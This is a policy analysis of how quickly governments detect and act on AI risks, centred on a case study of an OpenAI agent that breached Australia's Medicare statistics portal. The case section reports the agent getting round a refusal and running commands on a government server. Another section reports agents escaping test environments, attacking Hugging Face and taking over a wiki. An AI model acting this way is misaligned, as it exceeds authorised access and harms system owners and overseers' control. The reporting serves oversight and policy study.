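# How quickly government agencies can respond to emerging AI risks, and what slows a warning inside them

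## What counts as a fast enough response

Advanced AI models can find flaws in software, write code that attacks those flaws and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that train them (developers) usually see a new danger first, though sometimes an outside researcher or a victim does. Government agencies tend to hear of it second-hand. Before an agency can reduce the danger, it has to receive a warning, which is information suggesting that an AI system has caused serious harm or could soon cause it. Officials then have to check the warning and get it to those with the power to act on it. Judging whether a government responds fast enough requires estimates of both how long this process takes and how long it can safely take.

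### Six steps and a test

1. Notice: someone sees a sign of the danger, perhaps in a test result, a log file or an attack.
2. Report: that person or company tells a government.
3. Check: officials sort the report by credibility and urgency (triage), then investigate whether it is true.
4. Escalate: they pass it to someone with more authority, inside the agency or in another one.
5. Decide: a person or body with the authority chooses what to do.
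6. Act: the government does something that lowers the risk, such as ordering a fix or restricting access to a model.

Response time is the total time taken by the six steps, from the first sign of a danger to a government action that reduces it. It includes any time before someone looks at the sign, and any days added when a decision-maker sends a report back for more checking. An announcement does not end it. Counting from the first sign matters because the first two steps can take up most of the time. An OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026).

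A response is fast enough if the response time is shorter than the available window, which starts at the same first sign and ends when action can no longer prevent the harm. The window is harder to measure, and officials rarely know its length when a warning arrives, because it depends on what attackers and other developers do next. It also depends on the remedy, since a fix that takes two months to install has to start two months before the harm.

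A handful of public bodies do much of the checking and acting:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models.
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend government and critical networks, and can order federal civilian agencies to fix theirs.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models for the British government and has no power to block a release.
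- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- Australia's AI Safety Institute, a new agency, monitors, tests and analyses AI models.
- The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, gives technical help to organisations under attack, as Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke explained in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Launch of Horizon 2 of the Australian Cyber Security Strategy* (2026).

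### How long the window stays open

When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, a government has months to respond, roughly until an open-weight model matches it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model's parameters private and can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so restricting the closed model achieves much less once an open-weight model has the same skill.

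Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by four months on average since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For cyber attack skills, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months as of July 2026. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer such networks to test on.

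The evidence on whether the window is steadily closing is mixed. UK AISI reports that it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025, but the dated entries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggest, if anything, that it has widened. They put the general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026, and the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. These series use different tests and models. Four months is a sensible planning figure because it is near the short end of these estimates, but the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

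Past lags are also an uncertain guide to planning for the next model. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It declines to predict whether open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than the measured one.

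A second class of danger leaves only hours to respond. When a software maker publishes a patch, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then build an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to use on anyone who hasn't installed the patch. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic tested its AI model Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 patches to the core of Windows, and the model built 8 working exploits from each set. It produced its first rough demonstration against Windows within 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight full Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

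A government could use the months-long window to prepare for the hours-long one. When Axios published those results on June 8, they described a closed model that Anthropic could restrict. On October 29, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The tests were not identical, but the reports came less than five months apart, which is about how long a government had to prepare.

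### Where the ten-hour figure comes from

In November 2026 Burke said that AI had cut the time between a software flaw's detection and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news compilation partly written by AI, paraphrases the remark and gives no source for the figures. They do not appear in his June speech on cyber security, where he said that frontier AI had not changed the nature of vulnerabilities but had improved attackers' ability to exploit them.

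The most likely origin of Burke's figures is the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks "time to exploit". Sergej Epp, the security chief of the software company Sysdig, built it from 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, according to Resilient Cyber. Agilicus' *Time To Exploit Approaches Zero* (2026) puts the times on the clock's graph at 2.5 years in 2018 and 8 hours in 2026. These figures are close enough to Burke's to suggest that he or his staff had seen some version of the graph, but the resemblance is the only evidence.

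If so, the source is unreliable. When Jericho (2026) examined the site in March for *Zero Day Clock*, it showed the time to exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days. By August the average for 2026 was below zero, according to the security vendor StackHawk (2026), meaning that exploitation typically came before disclosure. A figure that changes this much in five months is a poor basis for policy. Jericho, who works on a rival database, also found that the site mixed two definitions. One runs from a flaw's publication in CVE, the standard public list of software flaws, to a confirmed attack. The other runs from the flaw's first public disclosure to the availability of exploit code. The starting points can be years apart, because a flaw may enter CVE long after it becomes public. Burke spoke of detection, which can come before either starting point.

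The clock's long starting figure is its weakest part, because neither of the catalogues of exploited flaws it relies on existed in 2018. Its early years rest on thin data assembled afterwards. The recent figures are also biased, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 can enter the 2026 average only if someone has already exploited it, while the 2018 average can include flaws first exploited years later. The latest year would therefore look fast even if attackers' speed had never changed. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reproduces a separate series from the security firm Mandiant, which also falls but starts much lower, going from 63 days in 2018–19 to about minus 7 days in 2025.

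VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is a better check, partly because VulnCheck sells security data and supplies some of the data behind the clock. The report covers the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and measures back to when each was published. The median gap was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, similar to VulnCheck's counts for 2024 and 2025. This method has the opposite bias, because it includes old flaws that attackers exploited late. The median can also hide a dangerous minority, since attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 on or before the day of publication.

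So ten hours does not describe the typical flaw, and the fall from two and a half years is probably largely an artefact of the data. But ten hours is a reasonable estimate of how quickly a skilled attacker with a current model could strike after a patch becomes public, and if anything slightly long, given Anthropic's 5.7 hours. Guidance from two government agencies also puts the time in hours, though neither gives a new measurement. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of exploits "within hours", and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) says AI can "reportedly" cut the work from months to hours.

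### Nine days against four months and against ten hours

Suppose an agency takes nine days to respond to a warning: one to notice, two to report, two to check, two to escalate, one to decide and one to act. If officials learn that a closed model has a dangerous skill and have four months (about 120 days) to protect likely targets before an open-weight model catches up, the response uses 7.5% of that window and leaves 111 days for the remedy. If organisations need 55 days on average to fix a known flaw, as xm4ch1ne projects for 2026, the government has to issue its instruction by about day 65. A nine-day response easily meets that deadline and leaves time to check the evidence again or consult the developer, which would probably be wise.

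If a response is needed within ten hours, the same nine-day process (216 hours) finishes 206 hours late. Removing any one of the six steps would still leave at least seven days, and halving the time for all six would leave 108 hours. To meet the deadline, the agency would have to work more than 21 times faster, which no plausible amount of effort could achieve with the same six steps.

Agencies can get closer to a fast enough response by removing steps in advance. A pre-agreed trigger is a condition that sets off a named action without a fresh decision. One of CISA's 2026 directives works much like this, so no official has to argue the case for each flaw. As VulnCheck describes it, the directive recommends patching within as little as three days when, for example, a flaw shows evidence of exploitation or a system is exposed to the public internet. But three days is 72 hours, which is still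 seven times too long, and Axios notes that security teams often have to test a patch before installing it and that many patches require downtime. When attackers move first, as with VulnCheck's 23%, there is no time between publication and attack. Only protection already in place helps in those cases, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be online.

The agency that takes nine days to respond is therefore fast enough for one danger and far too slow for another in the same week. A single average response time for a government would be of little use.

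### The pacing problem and the case for delay

Law moves more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. It delays the last two of the six steps when no existing power covers the danger and someone has to create one, by statute or by rulemaking that can take several times as long as a four-month window. Head Topics reports that the OpenAI agent that reached Medicare's data broke no current Australian law. The problem is much milder where the authority already exists. CISA, for example, did not need a new statute to issue its patching directive.

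Officials often can't tell early on which dangers are real, which makes speed harder to defend. The British scholar David Collingridge described the reason, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

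Officials faced a version of Collingridge's dilemma in 2026. Anthropic warned in April that AI could find software flaws on a dangerous scale, and claimed in May that its model had produced 23,019 findings. By mid-year, VulnCheck had traced 126 of them to published flaws and found that attackers had exploited only one. It concluded that the danger had been "overhyped relative to the evidence". Officials who acted on the April warning would have had striking laboratory results but almost no recorded harm. Waiting for harm, however, would have risked waiting until after an open-weight release, when, as UK AISI points out, the options to monitor users or withdraw the model are permanently lost. Collingridge was writing about technologies that are expensive to change once established, but a file that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled at any price.

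One counterargument is that haste makes bad rules and slow procedure protects people. Lorna Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, begins with a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that required the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of release. She argues that deliberation often reveals risks that a rush would miss. She contrasts the EU's long debate over its AI Act, which dealt with bias and accountability, with China's COVID-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped people in lockdown with no effective way to challenge the result. Her examples are brief and mostly concern governments adopting AI rather than responding to a danger. But her point about being able to challenge a decision applies to both, because a developer ordered to withdraw a model, and the model's users, have an interest in seeing the evidence and answering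 it.

The weight this deserves depends on the action and the step. A temporary restriction based on a false alarm can lapse after two weeks, while a hurried statute can bind people for years. Deliberation happens mainly when officials check a warning and decide how to respond, so getting a misdirected report to the right office sooner would not reduce it. Enow proposes that elected representatives set the boundaries in advance and that standing expert bodies make rapid technical decisions, subject to audit. This would shorten the fifth step while keeping oversight, but it would not make warnings arrive sooner.

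## A recorded case: the OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The breach of Medicare's statistics has an unusually detailed public record, so readers can work out how long each step took and who had the warning at the time. On November 23, 2026, Katy Gallagher, Australia's Minister for Government Services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, arranges them into a timeline that gives some events to the minute. Messages written at the time are better evidence than later accounts from ministers or OpenAI, though they do not capture phone calls.

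### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, runs the site. Information Age reported in September that the agent began with routine lookups and, when the site refused some of its requests, found a way around the refusal.

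OpenAI later told the agency by email that the agent could send instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and the server would carry them out. The agent used this to read parts of the site's program files and settings, list other files, and create and read back a small test file. Such a flaw is among the most serious a website can have, because the damage depends mostly on what else the server holds or connects to. In this case there was little to find, because the portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held no patient records. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names.

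Ministers' early account of the other websites involved has not held up well. On September 24 Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agents' contact with three other government sites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. But the timeline from the tabled documents includes the failed attempt on the Institute's non-public data, which is hard to call normal even though nothing private got out. By October 6 OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Marles spoke five days after the centre of government first heard of the incident, and officials who prefer to check before speaking could fairly cite his statement in support.

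### The timeline

Published dates for the case differ by a day because of time zones. The breach happened early on June 19 in Canberra, which was still June 18 in California. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42am on September 10 in Canberra, which was 9:42am on September 9 in San Francisco. The email came 83 days after the breach on either calendar. The figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

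The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time and counts calendar days. Its percentages are shares of the 92 days between the breach and the day the news reached the Prime Minister's office.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | Share of 92 days | What held the warning up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5am | The agent breaches the portal | – | – | – |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 | 58.7% | Nobody had noticed |
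| September 10, 2:42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 29 | 31.5% | OpenAI wanted more facts |
| September 11, 2:12pm | Services Australia finds the email | 1 | 1.1% | An inbox check |
| September 14 | Staff begin to test whether the flaw is real | 3 | 3.3% | A weekend |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and report it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 1 | 1.1% | Proof of the flaw |
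| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 4 | 4.3% | Probably a decision on whom to tell |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 5 | – | Preparing to go public |

The September 19 date is nine days after the email, based on Information Age's report of how long the news took to reach those offices. That day was a Saturday, which fits Albanese's account that he heard "on the weekend". He made the announcement in New York, where it was still September 23. *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) had reported the announcement by 8:06am on September 24, Canberra time.

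On these figures, 83 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in government, and the government's own handling took the other nine. Nobody noticed the intruder for the first 54 days, nearly 60% of the total. OpenAI then knew for 29 days, a little under a third, before it told the government. The government's share of the delay is at least its nine days of handling, about a tenth of the total, and arguably more, because Services Australia could have noticed the intruder on its own server during the first 54 days and didn't.

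### Why it took OpenAI 83 days

OpenAI found the breach by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had started this review after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. So the company's records contained evidence of the Medicare breach from the first day, but nobody looked until after a separate and much more public incident. By early October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models go through about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

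Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email. He also said the breach was "not super-sophisticated", which makes the government's failure to detect it look worse.

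OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon gave the hearing much the same reason and conceded that waiting had been the wrong decision. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell people early with partial information, and to use channels that would reach several parts of government.

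OpenAI did some useful work in those 29 days. By September 10 it could explain how the model got in and report that a review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or credentials. Ruling out such access takes longer than describing what happened. OpenAI also had many other incidents to sort through, and by the October hearing it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. But it could have sent a short first notice without waiting for any of this. OpenAI knew of a working way into a government server for at least 29 days before the agency that could have closed it found out.

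OpenAI also had a much better way to tell the government. Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email. Head Topics reports that the government had not been formally told by then. Altman may not have known about one incident among so many, but his security team had documented it about three weeks before the meeting. If he had mentioned it, Marles would have known about two weeks before the Prime Minister's office did, and the warning would not have depended on an email inbox. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC, reports that Altman later acknowledged "problems with protocols" when Albanese spoke to him.

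### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI's email went unnoticed for 35 and a half hours. The company had sent it to an address where members of the public, typically security researchers, report possible flaws. Services Australia's cyber security team checks that inbox in what the documents call a "daily sweep", and found the email in Friday afternoon's sweep. The email had arrived before dawn on Thursday, so either nobody checked the inbox that day or someone checked and missed it. This delay is probably the easiest in the case to remove, since an automatic alert on messages from major AI developers would have cut it to minutes.

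The team began triage on Friday but did not start testing the flaw until Monday, September 14. The delay probably had more to do with how urgent the email looked on Friday afternoon than with a lack of staff, since Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre runs around the clock and its analysts worked on this flaw through Monday night. Testing took about a day, so if it had begun on Friday, the agency would probably have had its answer on Saturday.

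The way OpenAI wrote the email may have made it look routine. It was a five-paragraph notice of a "security vulnerability", signed "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents, cites Guardian Australia as reporting that OpenAI used AI to help write it. Cyber security staff who are told of a flaw test whether it exists. So on Monday the agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives there an early warning about "a potential vulnerability".

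But the email also contained a developer's admission that its AI model had broken into a government system, which no test of the server could confirm or refute. Officials only had to make sure the email came from OpenAI, and a phone call could have settled that. They could have told the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute on Friday while colleagues tested the flaw. Instead, they passed on neither piece of news until the flaw had been checked. OpenAI and Services Australia both wanted to establish the facts before telling anyone else, which delayed the company by 29 days and the agency by only a few.

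Services Australia confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15, with help from its penetration testers, who attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. It reported the incident the same day to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate. The news took another four days, the longest of the government's delays, to reach the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the federal response to major cyber incidents. A minister was briefed before Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV, so officials were passing on the news during those days, one recipient at a time. The most likely explanation is that no rule specified whom else Services Australia or the Cyber Security Centre should inform about an AI incident. This is an inference, but the government's later decision to review its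 "escalation pathways" supports it.

The AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear, although it was the one body involved that had been set up to understand how AI models behave. Officials had treated the email as a report about a website, and such reports go to cyber security staff.

Services Australia might well have moved faster in an emergency. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and officials with many reports to handle were right to put a small statistics portal behind anything that threatened payments or patient records. But during the first few days they had only OpenAI's word that the harm was small, and OpenAI had an interest in describing the damage its model did as minor. The agency may also be slower than most. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it handled only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy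 Controls Need Work*.

### How much a faster government would have helped

If Services Australia had found the email on Thursday morning, tested the flaw at once and told everyone as soon as it had proof, the nine days might have shrunk to one. The total would have fallen from 92 days to 84, a reduction of less than 9%. If OpenAI had written on August 12 and nothing else had changed, the total would have been 63 days.

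This difference could matter if a danger had to be fixed within four months and the fix took 55 days, because the government would have until about day 65 to issue its instruction. In the Medicare case, the centre of government heard on day 92, nearly four weeks too late. If the agency had been faster, the centre would still have missed the deadline by 19 days. An email on August 12 would have left two days to spare, assuming officials could decide what to do that quickly. The comparison is only illustrative, because one portal can be secured in much less than 55 days.

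If a developer reported a danger on the day it appeared, the nine days would be nearly the whole response time and would matter far more. The government had already told its agencies that days could be too long. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that a 2026 Department of Home Affairs advisory, mandatory for federal bodies, warned that frontier AI was shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from days to hours. Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw that an AI model had already exploited. Fortunately, the flaw was not public, so other attackers had no announcement or patch to work from.

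### The worry about who would announce first

According to Information Age, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. They had some reason to worry, because OpenAI was publishing accounts of its agents' misbehaviour at the time. ITPro reports that the company revealed six other cases the week before Albanese spoke.

There is a good security argument for fixing the flaw before announcing it, because an announcement tells attackers that an old government portal is vulnerable. There is also a political motive, because a government looks foolish if it learns of its own breach from a company's blog post. Either motive would produce the same anxious messages, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

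The fear of being beaten to the announcement can also speed up warnings inside a government. Staff who know that a story may break tomorrow have a strong reason to brief their minister today. This may have helped here, since the news that had stalled over one weekend reached the Prime Minister on the next. But officials hurried by publicity will put their effort into a statement and a line for the press, which do not make a server safer.

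### When the danger was reduced

OpenAI's email described two dangers, and the response times for them were very different. One was a flaw in the portal, which Services Australia could fix alone. It began "remediation and security hardening" without waiting for proof or permission, and that work was under way by Monday, September 14, the day before staff confirmed the flaw. That puts the earliest protective action at 87 days after the breach and four days after the email, well before the Prime Minister knew about the incident. Gallagher later asked for the portal's data to be moved to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better-protected site for public data.

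The other danger was that a developer's agents were breaking into systems nobody had told them to enter. Services Australia could address this only on its own websites. The central government could act from September 19, and by September 24 Albanese had complained directly to Altman and announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. These steps may have led OpenAI to take more care, but none of them required it to. By November 10, 144 days after the breach, the government had still not imposed any new obligation on developers, so its response to this danger was incomplete.

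The nine-day delay in informing the centre therefore did little harm to the portal. The same delay would do much more harm if a developer reported a model that was still attacking other agencies, because only a central body could warn them all.

### The rapid review

The government began a review on the day of the announcement. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led it, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covers what AI companies must report and how, whether existing offences and penalties are adequate, and the government's arrangements for sharing information and escalating incidents. Several of the bodies conducting the review had also handled the incident, and Services Australia was helping to assess its own performance.

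On November 10, after 47 days, Albanese released 18 recommendations and accepted them all. The government did not publish the review's findings, so the public cannot see how the reviewers judged the nine days. The tabled emails came out 13 days later, and only because a senator had asked for them.

Three of the recommendations bear most directly on how soon a government hears. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the department's published list and the Prime Minister's release, describes them as follows:

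- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers and others who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal law options, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

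Some press reports made this sound more settled than it was. Head Topics wrote that the recommendations included the creation of a criminal offence, but the recommendation was only that officials consider one, so accepting it was a modest commitment. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document sets no reporting rule and no start date. Albanese went further in his own remarks, promising a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently.

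A reporting deadline would have shortened only one part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of discovering the breach, the email would have arrived by August 15, 26 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. It could even make that kind of delay worse, since a company could avoid the deadline by never searching its old records.

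Criminal liability has the same problem, but more severely. The case for it is that fines are too weak. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". But this breach came to light because OpenAI looked for its own failures and reported them, and a company that faces prosecution over what it finds has less reason to do either. The protections in Recommendation 4 are meant to counter this, and Head Topics says companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The result will depend on whether that protection covers a developer that finds an incident late but reports it promptly, as OpenAI could have done in August.

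The June breach may also have broken existing law, although ministers suggested it had not. Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, as ITPro points out, and Marles said in September that the incident "definitely" raised that question. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The difficulty may be intent. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which suggests the government expects developers to say they never meant the agent to break in.

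Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out a proper way to notify the government of incidents. This could fix the problem of the public inbox fairly soon if the standards name an office that is staffed around the clock and responsible for telling the others. Binding rules will take longer because the government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Even a bill introduced on January 1 would come 196 days after the breach, and Parliament would still have to pass it.

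## Getting a warning into government

The Medicare warning reached the Australian government because the developer sent an email. Governments also learn of AI dangers from their own tests, intelligence, outside researchers, company employees and journalists. Each route misses dangers that another would catch. Most laws requiring anyone to report such dangers are very new or not yet in force.

### What each route catches and misses

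Only developers can watch a model throughout training and internal tests, so their reports can arrive earlier and contain more detail than any others. But a developer's report can't include what the company has overlooked. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company missed several signs that they were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A report also won't include what the company considers unimportant. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

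Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective uncovered the wiki episode, finding about 17,000 posts and rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published. Outsiders can find what a model leaves on the public internet and what they can get a released model to do, but they can't see unreleased models or a company's logs. They may also have nowhere obvious to send a warning, and if they publish details of a dangerous capability, attackers learn about it too.

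Journalists are good at finding out what a company knew and when. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. When OpenAI said its agents' activity had involved government websites but didn't name them, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal identified the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, MeriTalk reports. But reporters depend on a source who will talk or evidence that someone has already found, so they usually learn of a problem late.

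Government testing works best when officials know what to look for. Some tests need information that only governments hold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes work by CAISI and US national laboratories that uses classified data to assess chemical and biological risks. However, a test shows only what a model can do under set conditions. Testing would not have revealed what OpenAI's agents were doing on other people's websites. Officials can also test only the models they can access.

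Intelligence agencies are better placed to notice threats from hostile states and criminals, including attempts to steal a model. But they may be unable to share what they learn without exposing their sources or methods, so a warning can stay within one part of a government. Intelligence agencies are also a poor source of information about accidents inside a domestic company. CSET points out that the US government helped to fund and develop earlier technologies, which gave it inside knowledge that it lacks with frontier AI.

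An employee can report a danger that the company has noticed and kept to itself, but may lack legal protection for doing so. In an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. CSET wants whistleblowers to have a secure line to a body such as CAISI, protection from legal retaliation, and possibly payment to offset the damage to their careers. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation broadly enough to include deliberately isolating someone, but the company enforces the policy itself, so it protects employees less than a law would.

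### Who has to report, and how soon

The table is current as of late November 2026. The state deadlines come from the text of California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, and of New York's RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets no number of days for general-purpose models, but a voluntary code of practice for their developers does. The two EU deadlines below are from The Next Web's report on that code.

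| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A new state AI office | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | From January 1, 2027 |
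| Both state laws, urgent cases | Frontier developers | An "appropriate" authority, such as the police | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | As above |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | EU AI Office and national authorities | Deadlines include those for a serious cybersecurity breach and for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for the breach and 15 days for the harm, from awareness | Yes, since August 2025 |
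| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief, or 24 hours from payment | No |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) makes the victim responsible for reporting an incident. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company would have to report the break-in if it detected it. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, so victims' reports could reveal many incidents that developers miss.

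CIRCIA has produced no mandatory reports so far, because the duty to report begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The act became law in March 2022, and CISA proposed the rule in April 2024. The agency then missed dates for finalizing it in October 2025 and May 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. It missed another in September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still pending on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Industry had objected to the rule's scope, its cost and its overlap with existing duties. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) puts the effective date in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress set the three-day reporting deadline.

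### When the clock starts

The length of a reporting deadline matters less than what starts it. The deadline could run from the event itself, but a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. It could also run from discovery, or from when the developer has good reason to believe that something happened. If it runs from confirmation, the developer largely controls it by deciding when its investigation is complete.

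The Medicare breach shows how much it matters when a reporting deadline starts. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 and emailed Services Australia on September 10. If a law had required a report within 72 hours of confirmation, and OpenAI had treated its facts as confirmed on September 9, the email would have met the September 12 deadline even though it came four weeks after OpenAI documented the breach. If the 72 hours had started at reasonable belief, they would have ended on about August 15. Even California's longer limit of 15 days from discovery would have ended on about August 27, more than two weeks before September 12.

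New York's law mostly avoids this problem because a reasonable belief also starts its clock. The law firm Fisher Phillips mentions only the determination in its summary, which makes the law look weaker than it is. The law joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't say that the earlier one counts, so a developer could argue that it may wait for a formal determination. But a court would probably reject that reading, because it would leave the reasonable-belief wording with almost no effect.

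Reasonable belief is hard to define. Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE*, discussing the same test in CIRCIA, describes it as requiring less than a confirmed conclusion but still needing a factual basis. Companies also have to decide who makes that judgment. If an engineer sees the evidence on Monday and the only lawyer allowed to decide sees it the following week, the company may claim that its belief began when the lawyer saw it.

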